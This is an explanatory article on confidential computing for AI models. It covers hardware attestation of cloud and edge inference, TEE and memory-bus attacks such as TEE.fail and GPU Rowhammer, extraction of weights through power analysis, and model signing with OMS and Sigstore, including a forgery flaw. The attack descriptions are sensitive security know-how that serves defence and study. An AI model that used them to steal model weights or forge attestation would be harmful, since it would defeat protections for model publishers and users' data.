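On both routes, a dishonest host could still obtain genuine evidence from a well-behaved virtual machine, show it to the proxy and then ask the proxy to encrypt the data with the host's own key. To prevent this, Cohere's virtual machine generates a key pair at startup, keeps the private key in protected memory and places the public key in the evidence that the hardware signs. The proxy encrypts only to that key, so the host and the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, cannot read the data they carry.

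The proxy still needs a list of acceptable measurements. Cohere publishes them in signed policies, together with source code that outsiders can use to rebuild the software and compare the digests. The Trusted Computing Group considers a software digest useful only if someone has audited the software or can at least inspect it.

### Both processors need a check

Large models do most of their computing on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. The central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and sends data to the GPU. The gateway needs to check both, because a sound virtual machine could still pass the picture to a GPU in debug mode, where the host might read it. Software on an altered operating system could also copy the picture before the GPU received it.

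Cohere's policy therefore covers both chips. It requires that nobody can debug the virtual machine, that the GPU started with debugging off and that its confidential mode is active. It also compares the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's reference values. In RFC 9334, this combination of chips is a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and sends it on.

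The connection between the chips also needs protection. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support a protocol called SPDM that lets the encrypted link end inside the confidential virtual machine, so the host's operating system never handles readable data.

Google announced its first version of this for its own AI chips, TPUs, only in November 2026. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the new system, the TPU 8tx, pairs the accelerators with AMD processors. AMD's technology checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Google's confidential virtual machines run only on AMD and Intel processors, which probably explains why it did not use its own server processor, Axion.

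### Releasing the model's key

The same check can protect the publisher if it wants to offer its paid vision model on servers it doesn't own. The publisher uploads the encrypted weights and gives the decryption key to a key-release service, along with a list of approved measurements. When the virtual machine starts, it sends the service evidence for its CPU and GPU, including a public key it has just generated. If the evidence matches the approved measurements, the service encrypts the decryption key to that public key and sends it back. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

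Birkholz and colleagues note that the manufacturer may release to a customer's device either the model or a key to a copy already there.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes what each party can see and control. The platform's operator should see neither the weights nor the key. The business that supplies the data chooses the inputs and where the answers go, but doesn't see the weights. The publisher has no access to the business's stored data or the platform's logs. The parties don't need to read each other's source code if they agree on the approved software, the network connections it may open, what it may log and the conditions for releasing the key.

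NVIDIA itself lists gaps in the scheme. A publisher could supply malicious software, or the chain's application could write customers' pictures to an ordinary log. Whoever administers the key-release service could approve a bad measurement. The operator can still refuse to run the model, since confidential computing does not prevent outages.

The loss of speed seems modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Marcin Chrapek and colleagues ran language models on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs with and without the protection. The protection reduced throughput, the amount of text generated per second, by 4 to 8%, and the loss shrank as the researchers processed more requests together or used longer inputs. This fits the usual explanation that much of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which matters less when the GPU does more computing on the data it receives. On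 Intel CPUs alone, throughput fell by less than 10% and response time rose by less than 20%.

Cloud companies give vaguer descriptions of the performance penalty. Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact" for one of Google's newer GPU services, and Google claims a near-zero penalty for the TPU 8tx, but neither claim includes a figure.

### A phone that does the checking

A business can run a proxy and read policies, but few phone owners will. Apple built the check into the phone. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The original servers used Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system without the remote login tools that administrators normally use.

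Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone checks servers before sending them a request. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer returns a small group that should be ready. The phone checks each server's certificate and attested measurements, then encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it. It sends the request through a relay run by another company to hide its internet address. After answering, the server deletes the data. It also discards its storage encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes any remaining data unreadable.

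Apple writes the list of measurements that the phone accepts. If the list were only signed, Apple could sign a special version of the software that kept users' requests and run it on a few servers. To make this hard to hide, Apple has to enter every release in a transparency log, a public record from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed. The phone sends data only to servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can compare each image with its entry and look for anything suspicious.

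Apple may publish the software images up to 90 days after the log entry. During that time, a phone can send data to software that nobody outside Apple has inspected. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so researchers mostly have to work from the compiled programs. The log lets anyone who checks it discover a secret release later, which should deter Apple from trying one.

Unlike the chip makers, Apple treats a skilled attacker with physical access to a server as a threat. It photographs components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival in front of an outside observer. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the controls over this kind of server provisioning for the year to April 2026, with Ernst & Young as the auditor.

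Apple assumes that an attacker may still compromise a server, so it limits how much data the attacker can get from any one of them. If there were 10,000 servers and each request were encrypted for 20 of them, one compromised server could read about one request in 500, assuming the requests spread evenly. The load balancer has no identifying information about the user, so the attacker cannot easily steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server.

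In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) explains that these servers combine Intel's TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all the software, but Google now guards the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two added safeguards. Apple lists all the Google hardware in the fleet in a ledger that, again, it can only add to. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview period.

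Google would normally keep the software that runs beneath the virtual machines private. For this service, the two companies built an open-source version that outsiders can inspect, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

The phone no longer checks every server itself. Apple's revised security guide has a chapter on servers that validate other servers' attestations for the phone, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded. The guide also describes agents that use tools across several servers. A phone could hardly check each server as the work proceeds, but a fault in the first server's checking code would now affect the others.

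Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, gave outsiders less to verify at launch. Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and promised further attestation later. NCC Group (2025) examined selected parts of the service, including the relay that hides users' addresses and the code that matches software to a transparency log.

In September 2026 Google announced a memory for Private AI Compute that lasts between requests and is available across a user's devices (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). A lasting memory has to survive software updates, so somebody must decide which future releases may decrypt it, and a user who accepted today's software has not seen those releases. Apple's basic design avoids this problem because the server deletes everything after answering, which leaves no old data for a later release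 to read.

Smaller developers can now build something similar with open-source kits from Google, which let an application check that a server is running approved software in a TEE before encrypting a prompt for that server.

### Flaws in the software and the chips

Attestation can fail without anyone physically tampering with a server. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj found a mistake in a check that a Private Cloud Compute server runs at startup. Selmanaj used it to write files with the system's highest privileges and to divert data linked to AI requests to another machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. The case gives some support to Apple's decision to open the system to researchers, but it also shows that the approved software can contain the vulnerability.

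The processors have had such flaws too. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and two attacks on TDX followed in 2024, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking their own low-level code, so an attacker could load a malicious version. A year later, Google Cloud reported a vulnerability in TDX's firmware and began to address it.

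Attestation helps repair this kind of flaw. The evidence includes the security version of the processor's firmware, so once the manufacturer issues a fix, relying parties can raise the minimum version they accept and refuse all machines that lack the fix. But this only works if a fix exists and the machine's signing key is still secret.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025 researchers published three attacks that software updates cannot prevent. In all three, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to access the encrypted data that passes between them. SGX, in the table, is an older Intel TEE that isolates part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

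| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Guarantees that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through stolen keys, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |

Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, so the attack seemed feasible only for intelligence agencies. At $1,000, a dishonest technician could afford the equipment, but would still need physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek notes, and a good deal of skill.

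TEE.fail works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, according to SC Media. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell when a value repeats and use such patterns to recover secrets. Encryption that changed every time would have to store extra data for each block of memory, which would take up space and reduce speed.

The stolen secrets include the keys that sign evidence. The TEE.fail researchers obtained some of these keys from fully updated machines in trusted status (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with such a key can forge evidence for an unprotected machine by copying in the approved measurements and signing a fresh nonce. The signature is genuine, so a remote verifier cannot detect the forgery. The researchers used stolen keys this way to run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing the check for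 NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

The attacker may not need access to the servers that hold the victim's data. If a policy accepts every genuine processor of a certain type, a key taken from a server bought second-hand is enough, at least until the manufacturer revokes it. A relying party can reduce this risk by accepting only processors it knows, as Apple's ledger of Google's hardware does for Private Cloud Compute. Requiring two independent roots of trust should also prevent an attack that uses only one stolen key.

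The manufacturers do not consider TEE.fail a defect they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position, and NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

The manufacturers document this exclusion, and it is reasonable for many customers. A chain that fears a hacker on the internet, or a curious administrator working remotely, still gets most of the protection it paid for. But cloud providers sell these systems with the promise that even the provider cannot see the data, and the provider's staff have keys to the building. Protection against them now depends largely on locks, cameras and staff checks, which the customer cannot verify through attestation.

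Checking the verifier doesn't remove this problem. Intel offers evidence that its Trust Authority runs unmodified code, and Cohere recommends checking that evidence as protection even against a rogue operator of the service. But the evidence comes from SGX, which all three attacks broke. A rogue operator with the machines in its own building would be well placed to carry out those attacks.

### The chip maker and the building's owner

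Anyone who relies on this evidence must still trust the chip manufacturer, which certifies the signing key, writes firmware that nobody else can fully inspect, and decides which flaws to repair. Some manufacturers generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, so users must also trust everyone who handled it in the factory. Birkholz and colleagues note that protecting such a key in transit requires another key, which someone must already have delivered safely.

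Using chips from separate companies makes collusion harder, as the Trusted Computing Group argues, but cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. In the Google version of Private Cloud Compute, Google makes the Titan chip and also guards the servers. Apple's second root of trust limits the damage if Titan fails, but Intel's and NVIDIA's chips are in the same building.

A government that can give orders to the provider is harder to defend against than a dishonest technician. It could order the provider to install altered software, and the Trusted Computing Group concedes that a digest alone would then mean nothing to the customer. A public log would at least prevent the provider from hiding the release, as long as the signing keys are still safe. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they run, and found none adequate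 when a state with strong technical abilities runs the model.

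## How a model is protected and checked on a device others can touch

Physical access is even easier at the edge than in a data centre. The publisher wants to keep the vision model's weights secret from anyone who can enter the back room of shop 12. The chain wants to know that the gateway still runs the model it bought, and that the flags on the assistant's screen come from that model.

### Four kinds of attacker

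Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, sort attackers by the access they have:

- **Queries.** The attacker can choose what the camera sees and observe the results.
- **Software control.** The attacker has taken over an application, a driver or the operating system.
- **Captured device.** The attacker can read the device's storage, use its debugging connectors, measure its power use and try to cause faults in its calculations.
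- **Laboratory.** The attacker can also open the chip's package and place probes on the circuits inside.

These profiles overlap. The CLKSCREW and Plundervolt attacks caused faults inside TEEs by misusing the processor's power controls, which software can access. Conversely, someone who steals the gateway doesn't automatically gain access to its protected memory. A claim that a device is secure therefore means little without stated limits on the attacker's queries, power readings, time, equipment and number of captured devices.

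Oesch and colleagues assess eight defences against these profiles.

| Defence | Attackers it addresses | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot, signed updates, rollback prevention | Software control, captured device | Unapproved software and outdated versions | An approved model may itself be malicious |
| TEE | Software control, some captured devices | Other software reading the model or its keys | Physical resistance and cover for attached chips vary |
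| Protected FPGA configuration (an FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire) | Software control, captured device | Copying or altering the circuit design | Weights in outside memory, leaks while running |
| Masking and hiding of calculations | Some captured devices | Easy reading of secrets from power use | High cost, attackers who adapt |
| A different model on each device | Any, after a theft | Reusing one attack on every device | Shared credentials and software flaws |
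| A model tied to one device's hardware | Queries to captured device, depending on the scheme | Running a copied file elsewhere | Imitating the model through queries |
| Attestation and monitoring | Software control, captured device | Unapproved software going unnoticed | Untested inputs, future behaviour |
| Watermarks | Any, after a theft | Disputes over who owns a stolen model | Private use of that model |

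None of the eight defences protects against the laboratory attacker on its own. Oesch and colleagues want separate evidence of physical protection before anyone claims to protect against that attacker. Giving each shop a different model is an unproven defence, because a doctored picture that fools one model often fools separately trained ones.

### Starting only approved software

Secure boot decides on the device itself whether a program may start, so it also works when the shop has no internet connection.

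When the gateway powers on, its processor runs code in read-only memory. This code reads the digest of a public key from fuses, tiny components that the factory sets permanently. It checks that the key supplied with the bootloader has this digest, and then uses the key to verify the bootloader's signature. If the signature is valid, the bootloader starts and checks the next program in the same way, and so on up to the program that runs the model. If an intruder replaces any of these files, the gateway does not start.

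Updates need the same check. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) describes a small board with two storage slots. The board saves a new version in the download slot, and at the next restart the bootloader verifies it before copying it to the active slot, so a forged or damaged download never replaces the working version. On a board with 2 MB of storage, the spare slot cuts the room for a model from about 1,282 kB to 641 kB, which was too little for the largest model in the test.

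A signature check alone would still accept last spring's flawed version. To prevent this rollback, the device can store the lowest version number it may accept in a counter that only goes up. Once the gateway has installed version 7, which fixes a flaw in version 6, it raises the counter to 7 and rejects version 6. This makes honest mistakes harder to undo. If version 7 turns out to miss half the thefts, the chain cannot reinstall version 6, and the publisher has to sign the old model again as version 8. The counter also doesn't stop a gateway that never received version 7 from accepting version 6.

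Oesch and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that lists the approved model, the software that runs it, the accelerator's settings and the preprocessing that prepares each picture for the model. An intruder could alter the preprocessing to make the gateway miss thefts without changing the model file.

### Why the protected area often holds only part of a model

Secure boot doesn't keep the weights secret. Encrypting the model file doesn't either, because the gateway has to decrypt the weights to use them. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected and others encrypted only the file, which left the decrypted weights in memory for attackers to copy.

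Many edge devices have a TEE called Arm TrustZone. It divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The hardware prevents the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory.

The secure world often has too little memory to run a whole model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with 64 KB of secure working memory and a small image model that needed 76 KB. Phones have far more memory, but their models are larger too. Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, takes about 8 GB in compressed form, and ordinary phones have at most 24 GB for everything they run. The secure world also usually cannot use the chip that speeds up AI calculations. Without it, Wang and colleagues' test board needed 164 seconds just to read a prompt of 512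 tokens, or a few hundred words.

Designers therefore split the model. DarkneTZ puts some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) in TrustZone and leaves the others in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the device's software can read them. The layers in TrustZone may not stay secret either. Developers often make a private model by adapting a public one, and the research behind another system, TEESlice, showed that an attacker can use the public original to steal the private model. TEESlice separates the private parts before training and protects only those. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), an attacker should then learn no more from the exposed parts than from querying the model. Wang and colleagues object that the publisher has to modify the model to use TEESlice.

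Other designs mask the data and send the heavy multiplication to an unprotected GPU. Suppose the TEE needs the product aW, where a is the data and W is a table of weights that the TEE has already scrambled. The TEE adds a secret random vector m to the data, the GPU returns (a + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW to get aW. But calculating mW for a fresh m takes as much work as calculating aW directly. Many systems therefore prepare a few random vectors and their products with W in advance, and combine these to make new ones.

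Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. The mixtures all fall within a small, fixed set of patterns, which an observer can work out from enough mixtures. Their attack recovered the secrets of one layer of a LLaMA-3 8B model in about six minutes. The same weakness let them bypass checks meant to catch a GPU returning false results. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, another scheme for disguising weights.

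Splitting may also become less necessary. Wang and colleagues ran all of Llama-3-8B inside TrustZone. Their system loads and decrypts weights shortly before they are needed, and switches the accelerator between TrustZone's secure and normal worlds. Compared with running the model unprotected, the wait for the first word grew by 5.2–28.3% on average, and the rest of the answer came 1.3–4.9% more slowly. The more serious drawback for the shop is that TrustZone doesn't encrypt its memory, so Wang and colleagues don't claim to protect against physical attacks on it.

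### A signed and encrypted model that works offline

Even when a model fits, developers usually have to rewrite its software for the secure world, whose operating system lacks many standard functions. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this rewriting by using WebAssembly, a program format that many kinds of computer can run. The publisher compiles the model into a WebAssembly program, and a small runtime inside TrustZone runs it.

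During setup, the publisher burns a secret key into fuses that only the secure world can read. It then encrypts and signs the model and delivers it over the network or on a storage device. The normal world passes the encrypted file to the secure world, which verifies the signature, derives the decryption key from the secret in the fuses, and decrypts and runs the model. The gateway needs no server for this. The publisher should burn a different secret into each gateway, because a thief who extracted a shared secret from one gateway could decrypt the model for all of them.

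In tests of the design on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and similar machines, a set of standard calculations took 22% longer in WebAssembly than in software written specially for the secure world. MobileNetV2, an image model, took 5.6% longer to run as a WebAssembly program inside TrustZone than outside it.

The 5.6% figure understates the slowdown from the protection, because ordinary Linux software ran the model in about half the time. The design also can't use the GPU or several processor threads at once, which provide much of such a computer's speed. The running times leave out decryption and the signature check, which happen at startup. The researchers could not test software written specially for MobileNetV2 in the secure world because the program was too large to load. They also exclude physical attacks.

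### Reading weights from a captured device's power use

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes. An attacker can record the power use many times, predict the pattern that each possible weight would produce, and keep the weight whose predicted pattern best fits the recordings. Engineers first used this method to steal cryptographic keys.

Model weights are much harder to steal this way than encryption keys. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free recordings. The attacker needed fewer than ten to find a key for AES, the usual encryption method, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the weights of even a simple neural network. One reason is that models add up many numbers with limited precision, and rounding can make different candidate weights give the same sum. The data also vary less in deeper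 layers, so the attacker has less to compare.

A thief may be content with a model that works about as well as the original. Producing such a copy took 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an eleven-layer one, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, a common image model. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering a full model exactly under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

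This offers the publisher limited reassurance, because the thief can instead attack the AES key and decrypt the exact weights from the file. Protecting the key's calculations also adds much less overhead than protecting the model's. Masking splits each secret value into random shares so that no single reading reveals it. In one set of neural network circuits cited by Oesch and colleagues, it increased a combined measure of chip area and delay about fivefold.

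### Proof that a program ran

Remote attestation doesn't show that the software it identifies produced a particular flag. The gateway could load the right model, pass the check and then send the cloud service a record that an intruder made up.

Kiri and colleagues address this with proof of execution, signed evidence that a certain program ran to completion on a certain device and produced a certain output. Their system works on cheap boards with a small version of TrustZone:

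1. The publisher installs a program that both reads the camera and runs the model. It stores the program's digest and the model's decryption key in the secure world.
2. The publisher signs a permission that lets one customer run the model a limited number of times. The limit hinders anyone trying to copy the model by asking it many questions.
3. The secure world checks the program against the stored digest, blocks the normal world from its memory and decrypts the private part of the model.
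4. The customer signs a request with a number higher than that of any earlier run. The secure world checks the signature, the number and the limit.
5. The secure world switches off interrupts, so that no other software can break in, and starts the program. The program takes a picture and runs the model on it.
6. When the program finishes, the secure world locks the memory again. It signs the identities of the program, model and publisher, together with the request's number and settings and the output. An incomplete run gets no signature.
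7. Whoever receives the output verifies the signature and compares each signed item with what it expected.

The signed items do not include the picture, so the verifier never has to see the shop's customers.

The program runs outside the secure world, in memory that the secure world temporarily protects. This means everyone has to trust only 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 if the secure world ran the model itself. A mistake in the camera software then cannot expose the device's signing key.

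The shielding added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. The signature takes another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth more, but Kiri and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because any system that authenticates its results would need one. Interrupts are off while the board processes each picture, so the board can't respond to anything else for more than a second. That is acceptable for a shop camera, but not for a controller that also operates a vehicle's brakes.

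The proof also depends on the program being correct and on nobody tampering with the hardware, since Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks. Someone who holds a photograph in front of the camera will still get a valid proof about the photograph.

A lighter scheme only identifies the model on the device. In *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, the board produces two signed tokens. The first describes the hardware and its basic software and is signed with the chip maker's key. The second describes the model, including its version, source and digest, and is signed with a key from the device's manufacturer or another company. The model token also contains a digest of the hardware token, so an attacker cannot combine a good model token from one board with a good hardware token from another. The publisher can update the model without asking the chip maker to change the hardware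 token.

Creating both tokens takes 27.8 milliseconds if the board uses a stored digest of the model, while the model itself takes 15 to 20 milliseconds to produce a result. But a stored digest can't reveal changes made to the model after the digest was saved. If the board hashes the model afresh and includes a description of its layers, attestation can take up to six times as long as producing one result. Even then, the ordinary software appears to pass the model to the secure side in pieces for hashing, so an intruder who controlled that software might submit a clean copy for hashing and run a different one.

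### Changes after loading

An attacker can also damage the weights in memory while the signed file stays intact. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program reads one row often enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit there changes. This attack, called Rowhammer, needs no access to the neighbouring data.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. It found only eight bits it could flip in the memory it tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent, which sets the number's size. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One such flip cut the accuracy of the image model ResNet50 from 80% to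 less than 0.1%. Flips in the bits that hold a weight's finer digits made almost no difference.

The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed in a vulnerable part of its memory. The researchers found no bit flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080. They also assumed that the owner had switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the memory can repair a single flipped bit. Switching it on slowed AI programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

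NVIDIA recommends ECC against these attacks, but it is no longer enough. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammered four NVIDIA GPU models more intensively and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. Some blocks of memory had two or three flipped bits. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and it can miss three. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and the paper also showed that an ordinary program could gain administrator rights.

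The gateway could detect altered weights by hashing them again in memory, but hashing an 8 GB model at 2 GB per second would take four seconds, which is too long to wait before every answer. If the gateway checks less often, it won't detect damage to the weights until the next check.

Two designs reduce the overhead of these checks. *Crossfire* (2025) computes a four-byte digest for each table of weights and starts a more detailed search when one doesn't match. A digest can take about 4.3 billion values, so it will almost always reveal a random flip, though an attacker who could choose the changes might search for ones that leave the digest unchanged. *SANAI* (2026) builds the check into the chip. It replaces the lowest bit of most weights with check bits calculated from the higher bits, so it needs no extra memory for weights, and it adds only 0.4–0.5% to the accelerator's area. It detects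 any single flipped bit but leaves the repair to other software. The overhead per answer grows with the number of weights, and the test model was small enough to fit on the chip.

### When a legitimate model fails the digest check

Storing check bits in the weights changes the model file and its digest, so the publisher would have to sign the version that already contains the check bits.

Weights can even change without any effect on the model's answers. Consider one layer of a neural network and the layer after it:

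h = ReLU(Wx + b)  
z = Vh + c

Here x is the input, h the values of the first layer's neurons and z the output. W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are further learned numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Now let P be a table that reorders the neurons and D one that multiplies each by a positive number, and replace the weights with

W' = DPW, b' = DPb, V' = VPᵀD⁻¹

The first layer now gives h' = ReLU(DP(Wx + b)) = DPh, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. In the next layer, D⁻¹ undoes the scaling and Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so the output is the same as before: V'h' = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh = Vh.

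For example, suppose the input is 2 and two neurons have W = (1, 3), b = (0, −1), V = (4, 5) and c = 0. The neurons give 2 and 5, and the output is 4·2 + 5·5 = 33. Swapping the neurons and then scaling them by 2 and 4 gives W' = (6, 4), b' = (−2, 0) and V' = (2.5, 1). The neurons now give 10 and 8, but the output is still 2.5·10 + 1·8 = 33. A layer with 100 neurons has more than 10^157 possible orders even without scaling, and nearly all of them would give the file a different digest.

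Oesch and colleagues suggest that a device could change its weights this way every time it starts, or even for every answer. An attacker who measures power use has to combine many recordings of the same calculation, which becomes harder if the weights keep changing. The method wouldn't stop anyone from copying the model through queries. Rounding can also cause small differences in the model's outputs, and the scaling fails for some alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, which many language models use.

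A verifier that accepts only the publisher's digest would reject such a device after the model's first change. Oesch and colleagues propose that the verifier instead approve the original model together with the code that changes it. The verifier would then have to distinguish a permitted change from a swapped model without learning the secret reordering, which they call an unsolved research problem.

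The chain can also test the function directly by sending the gateway canary inputs, which are pictures whose right answers the chain already knows. A legitimate reordering passes this test, and a model badly damaged by a bit flip fails at once. But a finite set of pictures can miss a hidden trigger, and a compromised gateway may recognise the test pictures and answer those correctly.

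## How a model from an outside developer is authenticated

Checking that a gateway's model hasn't changed is useful only if the chain installed the right model. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a digest recorded at installation shows only whether the file has changed since then. Evidence that it was the right file has to come from the publisher, usually as a signature.

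### One signature for a folder of files

A model usually consists of several files, and a change to any of them can change its output. Suppose the publisher's new version adds a short description to each flag, such as "3 items scanned, 1 missed". Besides the weights, this version needs a configuration file, which sets the number and size of the layers; a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with and back; and a template, the standard wording that the software puts around each request.

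An attacker can change the displayed text without changing the model's weights. If somebody swaps the tokenizer's entries for "scanned" and "missed", the model calculates exactly what it did before, but the assistant's screen shows "3 items missed, 1 scanned" instead of "3 items scanned, 1 missed".

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a list of all the files. If the publisher signed each file separately, the gateway would have to fetch and verify four signatures, and an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, because both signatures would be valid.

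OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for such signatures. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain its parts. For the vision model, the process looks like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same list.
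3. It signs the list.
4. It saves the list and the signature in a separate file next to the model. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any model format.
5. The gateway compares the signer with the one the chain expects and verifies the signature.
6. It computes the digest of each file on its own disk and compares it with the list.
7. It loads the model only if every digest matches.

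In this invented example, somebody has altered the tokenizer on the hub. The table gives the first four characters of each digest.

| File | Digest in the signed list | Digest on the gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 9c41 | 9c41 | Match |
| config.json | 07be | 07be | Match |
| tokenizer.json | e2d5 | 5a18 | No match |
| template.txt | b693 | b693 | Match |

The signature on the list is still valid, because the attacker didn't change the list. But the tokenizer doesn't match the list, so the gateway refuses the whole model. If the attacker also changed e2d5 to 5a18 in the list, the signature check would fail instead.

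CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads containing files that are not on the list. If a hub offers the same weights in several formats, a gateway that uses only one of them can skip checking the digests of the others.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying its signature just before the software loads the model into memory. If the gateway verified the signature only at download, an intruder could change the files on its disk afterwards.

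### Signing with a key that lasts ten minutes

A publisher that signs with an ordinary private key has to guard it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets the publisher use a key once and throw it away. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how this works for models:

1. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a login token, a signed statement of which account it controls.
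2. The publisher's software generates a new key pair. It signs the account name with the private key to prove that it holds that key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and the proof to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to the account. The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes.
4. The software signs the list of files. The publisher doesn't need the private key again.
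5. The software sends the list's digest, the signature and the certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and the proof along with the model.

An automated training system can go through the same steps with a workload identity in place of a person's account.

The proof in step 5 is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. If the log had four entries with digests d1 to d4, the top of the tree would be

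root = H( H(d1 || d2) || H(d3 || d4) )

The log proves that it contains the third entry by supplying d4 and H(d1 || d2). The gateway combines them with d3 to compute the root, then compares the result with the root that the log signed. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 digests. The publisher delivers the proof with the model, so the gateway can verify everything without an internet connection.

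The log can expose an unauthorised signature, though it can't prevent one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the reason for recording every signing as the risk that a rogue employee of the publisher signs a model without permission. The publisher still has to monitor the log and recognise entries it didn't intend, because otherwise the unauthorised model looks like any other release.

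A gateway may check the model a year after the certificate expired, so it needs evidence that the publisher signed the model during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Either the log entry or a timestamp signed by a separate service provides this evidence.

In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found a way around this time limit. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore accepted a defective public key for Ed25519, a common signature method. With this key, one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. An attacker who had stolen a single login token could get a certificate for the defective key and a timestamp for the fixed signature. The timestamp covers the signature, not the file, so the attacker could later use the certificate and timestamp with any file.

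Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python software on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw, and the details became public on 3 December. The OMS signing tool uses Sigstore's Python library, so a gateway with an old version of that library may still accept a forgery.

### Company certificates and bare keys

OMS doesn't require Sigstore. A publisher can also sign with a key certified by a company's own certificate authority, or with a key that has no certificate.

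| | Bare key | Company certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher has to guard | A private key, for years | A private key, until its certificate expires | A login account or an automated build system |
| What the gateway needs in advance | The public key | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | Sigstore's root keys, the publisher's account name and the login service |
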